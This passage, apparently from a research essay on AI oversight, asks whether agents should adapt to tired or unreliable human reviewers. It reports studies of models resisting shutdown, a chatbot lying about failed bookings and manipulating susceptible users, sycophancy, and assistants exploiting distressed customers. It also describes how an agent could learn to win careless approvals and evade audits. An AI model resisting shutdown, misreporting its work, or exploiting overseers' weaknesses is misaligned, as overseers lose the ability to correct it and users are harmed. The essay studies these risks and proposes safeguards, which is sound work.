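The worked example can be used to quantify the effect of these errors. The fresh helper catches 90% of dangerous actions and the tired one 15%. If the harm is 1,000, a machine that judges it correctly will ask the helper if they seem fresh and stop if they seem tired.

| Actual helper | Machine's estimate | Machine's choice | Value | Value of the best choice |
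|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh | Ask | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Fresh | Tired | Stop | 0 | 6.6 |
| Tired | Fresh | Ask | −8.4 | 0 |
| Tired | Tired | Stop | 0 | 0 |

The machine loses 8.4 if it trusts a tired helper it mistook for fresh, and 6.6 if it ignores a fresh helper it mistook for tired. Because these losses are similar, the machine should ask the helper when it estimates at least a 56% chance that the helper is fresh. With a harm of 100, the losses from the same mistakes are only 0.9 and 0.6.

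An error about the harm itself is more serious. If the machine estimates the harm at 100 when it is really 1,000, it will act alone when the helper looks tired. Acting alone is then worth −10.2, while stopping would have been worth 0. If the helper was actually fresh, asking would have been worth 6.6, so the two errors together reduce the value by 16.8. Even if the helper really was tired, asking would have been 1.8 better than acting alone.

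These figures don't justify asking tired people about everything. If the machine could only ask or act, asking a truly tired helper would be worthwhile only if at least a third of the machine's estimates of 100 should have been 1,000.

### The case for tracking reliability

People who think a machine should defer less to a less reliable human can argue that oversight is valuable only for the mistakes it prevents. A machine that sends every decision to a person looks supervised, but if that person approves 85% of dangerous actions, the machine still carries out most of them.

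They can also answer the example of the misjudged harm by saying that a machine should include doubts about its own estimates in the calculation. If it thought harms of 100 and 1,000 were equally likely, the expected harm would be 550. With a tired helper, acting alone would then be worth −1.2 and asking −0.7, so the machine would stop. On this view, the machine in the example was overconfident, and the remedy is better estimates rather than unconditional obedience.

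*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) offers some support. At each step, an agent chooses to act or ask, while a person chooses to trust or oversee. The person can intervene only by overseeing when the agent asks. Overman and Bayati prove that if the designer aligns the two players' incentives in a particular way and penalises the agent for asking, any move towards autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the person. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the overseer knew nothing about the agent's goal and picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near lava and act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without entering any lava. An overseer can therefore be useful without much skill, but this one never failed to recognise lava. The guarantee also depends on the designer getting the incentives right, because the person cannot override an agent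 that does not ask.

Another argument is that a machine has good reason to obey even without a special rule. Thorstad (2026) responds in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* to theorems which predict that many capable agents would resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that one prominent theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, and argues that a request is evidence that continuing could end in disaster, which an agent that cares about human preferences should take seriously.

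Thorstad also describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided an announced shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials while solving maths problems. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was necessary. Newer models have since replaced these three. As Thorstad describes it, the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues did not vary how reliable the person seemed. This matters because a request is weaker evidence if the machine thinks the person often makes mistakes, so Thorstad's argument gives the machine less reason to obey that person.

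### The case against letting the machine decide

The opposing view is that people need an off switch mainly for when the machine's estimates are wrong, so those estimates must not decide whether the switch works. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a person's preferences while learning what they are.

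Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. For half of all users the risky action is worth 2, and for the other half it is worth −50. In one robot in ten, a reversed sign in the code turns that −50 into 54. The faulty robot prefers the risky action for both kinds of user, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of cases it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can raise the average by at most 1.9, so people would do better without the robot.

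Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects more from continuing. But if programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the user can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9.

The faulty robot is uncertain about the user but not about the incorrect line of code. Carey uses this example to answer the proposal that a machine should include doubts about its own estimates. The machine can do so only for errors its designers thought of, and nobody can list every possible error or calculate with all of them.

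Carey also shows how Milli and colleagues' check can fail. Suppose a robot's model treats two different actions as one. The user always orders the better of the two, and the robot always carries out the worse one. Under its model, the robot predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the check and stops obeying. If the better action is "shut down", the robot will always ignore that order.

Hard-coding can also fail, because a faulty robot may avoid situations where the shutdown command works. A large reward for shutting down would make even working robots switch themselves off. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down works in one of Carey's examples, where avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails in another, where avoiding it leaves the robot slightly better off. Carey therefore wants a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough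 to verify, can override the rest of the system, and gives the system no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks this is feasible but does not provide a design.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being over whether the approach's response to human error is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds two reasons why even an uncertain machine might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that deferring would teach it what people prefer.

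In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) make the most careful formal case for obedience. They prove that a machine leaves people no worse off on average if it obeys every shutdown request, it ensures that the person is vigilant, and shutting it down does no harm in itself. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. They compare this machine with one that decides for itself when to shut down, even against instructions. Both may produce good results at first, but if the person's values change, the second machine may act against the new ones. Obedience and vigilance together keep the person in control as long as the change in values doesn't also make the person less vigilant.

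This proof treats an inattentive overseer as a failure that the machine must prevent. By that standard, a machine that detects its overseer's attention slipping should restore that attention or stop, rather than carry on alone. But the standard is extremely strict, because the person must never miss a necessary shutdown. Carey and Everitt also admit that applying their definitions directly requires knowing the person's true values, and a machine that knew them would have little need for instructions.

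### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, a robot has code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

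| System | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the user has to decide from the version alone. They will refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, for an overall average of 1. The pair do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so they agree only on version 2.0, and the overall average rises to 1.75.

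In a variant with three versions, the robot asked less when the user had more detailed information about the system. How often a machine asks is therefore a poor guide to its estimate of the person's reliability. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the robot can share all its information with the user, always deferring is again one of the best policies. In the file example, the user would then make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. A clearer request can remove a reason to bypass someone, much as Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompts helped reviewers tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

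*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a related game in which only the human knows what they want, and only the AI knows how good its proposals are. An overseer there may seem unreliable only because they lack information.

### Whether to ask and whether to obey

Part of the disagreement comes from combining the decision to ask for approval with the decision to obey someone who says "stop". The original game combines them because a robot that bypasses the person avoids both. But someone whose approval means little can still give a useful warning.

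The tired helper in the worked example catches only 15% of dangerous actions but wrongly stops only 2% of harmless ones. Their approval lowers the probability of danger from 2% to 1.7%, so it is hardly worth requesting. An objection raises the probability to 13%. Continuing after that objection would be worth −4.6 with a harm of 100, and −124 with a harm of 1,000. It would make sense only if the harm were below about 65, so a machine could be wrong to ignore this helper's objection even if it had been right not to ask for their approval.

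The toddler is different because a child who presses buttons at random is no more likely to press "stop" when something is wrong than when nothing is. The calculation could then favour ignoring the child, but the car does not have to make that judgement. The parents and the manufacturer can decide beforehand to give the switch to a remote adult instead of the child. People would then decide who has authority over the car, and the car could not take that authority away based on its running estimate of anyone's reliability.

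Such a rule will sometimes make the machine obey a mistaken order, so stopping has to be safe. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. For such a system, "stop" should mean ending its influence in an orderly way and handing control back to people.

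## Risks of an AI that adapts to its overseers' weaknesses

A system that always obeys a command to stop can still influence whether anyone gives it. In the earlier worked example, the fresh helper approves 10% of dangerous actions and the tired one approves 85%. A system that aims for good outcomes would wait for the fresh helper, while one that aims for approvals would have an incentive to ask the tired one. Both systems have the same estimate of the helper, so the danger depends mostly on what training rewards.

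### Targeting the few who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which AI companies can collect from users for free. In the experiment, other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected rated conversations and trained the model to produce more answers like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones.

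The simulated users discussed personal problems, tried to book travel, asked whether to do something harmful such as start smoking, or asked about politics. In the travel conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user could not see this. Users disliked hearing about the error, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip.

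In those first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic, so that as few as 2% of users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the background did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

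Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the travel conversations the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

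With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. An average over all users can easily hide harm to one in fifty. The added safety examples improved some scores but did not remove the behaviour.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in real products. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after such training.

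Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. An agent with access to a model of its helper would not have this limitation, because it could estimate when that person makes mistakes.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Several other changes may also have contributed. OpenAI released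 the update because automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters favour answers that accept a user's premise, training teaches the model that agreement is good and then strengthens the habit. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring sycophancy in three ways at each stage of training for three open models. In all nine comparisons, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

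Developers therefore cannot prevent sycophancy just by removing approval data. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured average agreement after training on prepared pairs of answers. They did not test whether repeated training on live ratings teaches a model to treat susceptible people differently.

A model can also exploit people's weaknesses because a company tells it to sell something. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 invented situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. One airline assistant first recommended a $420 refund to a customer who was short of money, but after the instruction it told the customer to take a $150 voucher because money was tight.

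To isolate the effect of a weakness, the researchers paired each message with a control that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." For both versions, they measured how much the secret instruction increased a model's use of the customer's statement as a reason to accept the promoted option. Fourteen models promoted the company's option, and twelve exploited distress or money worries. Across the nine open models, the increase was 6.7 percentage points greater for distressed customers than for calm ones, and 10.4 points greater for customers short of money than for those with plenty.

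The models did not exploit every weakness. The open models used customers' lack of knowledge less often than their knowledge, and whether a customer had nobody to talk to made no clear difference. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, so exploitation is not inevitable. Jiang, Li and colleagues did not test tiredness, and they measured what the assistants wrote rather than what customers did.

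*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models can adapt to the checks used in their training, which may make bad behaviour harder to detect instead of removing it.

### Training on tired approvals

Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent could learn to exploit tired reviewers without anyone intending it. A tired person approves a plan after a quick look, and the developer's records count the approval as a success. Training the next version on these records favours whatever gets approved easily, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Reviewers then have less reason to look closely, so their next approvals are even less informative.

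The worked example shows how tiredness weakens the training signal. Both helpers approve 98% of harmless actions, but the fresh helper approves 10% of dangerous ones and the tired helper approves 85%. The gap between the two approval rates is therefore 88 percentage points for the fresh helper and 13 for the tired one. Training on the tired helper's answers would still favour harmless actions, but the signal would be about a seventh as strong.

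An agent could do more damage through the way it presents its actions. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw only a short description approved more requests, both safe and unsafe, than those who saw an explanation of the combined effect. At the measured rates, if 1% of requests were unsafe, reviewers would approve 91.3% of requests with the short description and 85.2% with the fuller explanation. An agent trained only to win approvals would therefore learn to explain less, even if every reviewer were rested.

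An approval records what a person accepted but not why, so training on approvals can reinforce features that the person didn't care about. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a model deliberately trained to give better answers when it used the word "AI". Raters preferred those answers for their quality, and further training on the preferences raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to nearly 100%. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the answers with and without the word similar in quality. Approvals could likewise reinforce an agent's brief, confident style of summary if such summaries usually accompany good work.

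People may not notice when the record of their preferences is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and they missed 91% of the swaps. In a separate test, between a sixth and a third of the training labels had to be wrong before the reward signal lost half its strength, while the usual accuracy measure hardly changed. A moderate number of careless approvals may therefore do limited damage, but a developer who watched only accuracy could miss serious damage.

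The whole loop is a plausible hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown it in a deployed agent. Anthropic's testers provide some evidence that people approve more carelessly late in a session, and the chatbot experiment shows that training can produce a model that exploits weak feedback. Mitchell and colleagues cite the use of approval and task-completion rates to evaluate agents, but they do not show that developers train agents on clicks from tired reviewers. They also do not measure whether the resulting style makes reviewers less careful over time.

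Developers could use a model of their helpers to weaken the feedback loop by giving less weight to approvals from people who were probably tired. This would require a fairly accurate estimate of fatigue, and it would not correct rested reviewers' preference for short, agreeable summaries.

### When people practise less

Even a well-meaning system could make its helpers less capable by asking them less often. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators lose skill and awareness of what is happening, but they still have to step in when the machine fails. A system that models its helpers' reliability could add to this decline. If it asks a weak helper less often, the helper gets less practice and may become weaker, which gives the system reason to ask even less.

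The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun routinely using AI to highlight possible growths. They compared only procedures done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

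The decline may have had other causes. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the mix of patients could have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rates below are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

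| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their results without it, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. However, the 95% interval for their final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so the trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last stage, which makes it hard to judge them individually.

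Using AI may therefore erode skill, but this has not been established. Both studies also involved doctors who kept examining patients themselves while the AI pointed things out. Overseers get much less practice once a system stops asking them, so the Norwegian result is little reassurance in their case. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to receive many or few requests for several months, then compare how well the two groups judged the same new cases.

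### Surveillance, unequal errors and blame

To estimate when people are unreliable, a system has to record their behaviour, and perhaps their eyes or heartbeat. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the records to evaluate performance. Workers who expect that will have a reason to hide tiredness. The system's estimates would then be less accurate, and workers would be less likely to say "I am too tired to answer", which a safe system needs them to do.

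Sensors can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In the test-track study described earlier, sleep loss increased eye closure only in the younger drivers. A system that judged fatigue by eye closure would spare tired younger workers but keep sending requests to tired older ones, who would then make more of the recorded mistakes. A system would also take work or authority from rested people whom a sensor wrongly rated as tired. If this happened on 5% of rested shifts for one group and 15% for another, then over 200 rested shifts a person in the first group would lose work or authority 10 times and a person in the second 30 times.

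When managers judge reviewers by a measure, reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. A reviewer scored on review time can leave each request open for 20 seconds without reading it, and one scored on how often they disagree can refuse a few harmless actions. Mitchell and colleagues identify this risk as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, but they give no data on how reviewers of AI agents respond to being measured. Probe items are harder to pass without reading them, though people can learn to recognise them.

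The estimate also bears on who is responsible for an accident. Suppose a system rates a nurse's hit rate at 15%, asks for approval anyway, and then carries out a harmful action that the nurse approved. An ordinary log would show a human approval and could make the nurse look solely responsible. If the log included the estimate, it would also show that the system acted on an approval it had rated as nearly worthless. Companies could avoid creating this evidence by not keeping the estimate, so a rule about blame needs to require a record of the information the system had when it asked for approval.

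### EU rules on fatigue sensing and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not generally cover fatigue sensing, because the Act's preamble classes fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, citing systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Whether the ban covers attention tracking is less clear, because inferring boredom or interest from a face is much closer to reading emotions than measuring eyelid closure is.

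Other parts of the Act could still apply. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to monitor and evaluate workers, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A program that sent requests only to employees it rated as reliable would probably count as high-risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system, and must have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU data protection law already applies to these records, with stricter conditions for health data.

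The Act's duty of human oversight also covers only high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, guard against relying too much on the machine, interpret its output, and override it. Most coding agents are not high-risk under the Act, so the duty generally does not apply to their approval prompts. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

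| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on emotion inference at work and on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as managing workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The bans on manipulation only partly cover an agent that exploits a tired reviewer. One prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it does not list ordinary tiredness. Another prohibits harmful techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It could apply to an agent deliberately designed to exploit tiredness, but would be harder to apply to one that learned to do so in training.

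### Keeping the estimate away from the agent

One safeguard is to store the estimates of reviewers' reliability, fatigue and attention in a separate scheduler that the agent cannot read. The agent would submit a request, and the scheduler would choose the reviewer and the time. The agent would receive only the reviewer's decision, so it would not learn who had answered or how tired they were.

None of the studies described here tested this arrangement with a model of a tired overseer. Separation would probably help, since an AI can't adapt to individual differences it has no information about. But the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment picked out susceptible users from details in the conversation, without a separate estimate of their susceptibility. An agent that works with one person all day could similarly infer tiredness from short replies or the time of day. The scheduler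 could limit this by fixing the wording of each request before it selects a reviewer.

A company that wants fewer delays could also tell the scheduler to send requests to whoever approves fastest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an action if they benefit from its approval, and the same principle could apply to whoever controls the scheduler.

### Limiting what a low estimate can do

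Another safeguard is a fixed rule that when the system judges its overseer unreliable, it may only wait, stop or ask another reviewer. The system would then gain no freedom to act alone by tiring its overseer out. Euro NCAP tests cars for a similar response to an unresponsive driver, but those tests don't show whether the rule would make AI agents safer.

The rule can sacrifice a lot of value when little is at stake. With a potential harm of 100 in the worked example, stopping gives up the 7.8 that acting alone is worth. If the true harm might be 1,000, stopping is better only if the chance of that exceeds 43%. Waiting for a fresh helper often loses much less. People can also decide beforehand which kinds of action never need approval, as long as that list does not grow when the overseer gets tired.

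Requiring a minimum number of reviews from each overseer would give them some practice and keep the system's estimates of them up to date. For example, the system might send every overseer at least ten real requests a week, whatever their estimated reliability, and have a second reviewer check the dangerous ones. FALCON's training included a lower limit on the share of cases sent to the expert, but its simulated experts could not lose skill from lack of practice. No study described here has measured how many reviews people need to stay competent.

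### Random audits and checks on style

Audits provide evidence that doesn't depend on the original reviewer's attention. Suppose an auditor examines 171 randomly chosen approvals and recognises every dangerous action. The auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous action if the tired helper gave the approvals, and about a 30% chance if the fresh helper did. The sample should also include actions that the system took without asking, because a helper model that leads the system to send fewer requests could otherwise keep mistakes out of the audit.

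Training experiments suggest that even a little reliable checking can help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve reasoning problems from another model's verdicts. Late in training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get the other model to approve wrong solutions. Including the correct answers for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. Those answers were known in advance, though, while an auditor may need an hour to find out whether an agent's change to a database was safe. The experiment supports mixing verified cases into training, but it did not test audits of tired people.

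Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire, for instance whether its summaries become more confident or easier to skim. They present this as a new idea and have not tested it. A simple comparison of morning and evening requests could mislead, because people may leave routine jobs for the evening, and routine jobs need less explanation.

A better test would use paired messages, as the customer-assistant study did. Researchers could ask an agent to explain the same action twice, once with a note that the reviewer has just started and once with a note that the reviewer has already answered 60 requests. If the second explanation consistently left out more of the risks, the agent would be adapting to tiredness in a harmful way. A shorter explanation alone would not show this, since a tired person may need a simpler one.

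Automatic detectors could help with such checks, but they make many mistakes. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained detectors to separate replies that exploited a customer's situation from other sales talk. The best one was right 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the reply, while general-purpose models used as judges averaged at most 62%. If only one sales reply in a hundred were exploitative and the detector erred equally often on both kinds, fewer than one in twenty of its warnings would be correct. The detectors also performed worse on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training, so one trained without examples involving tired reviewers might miss many such cases.
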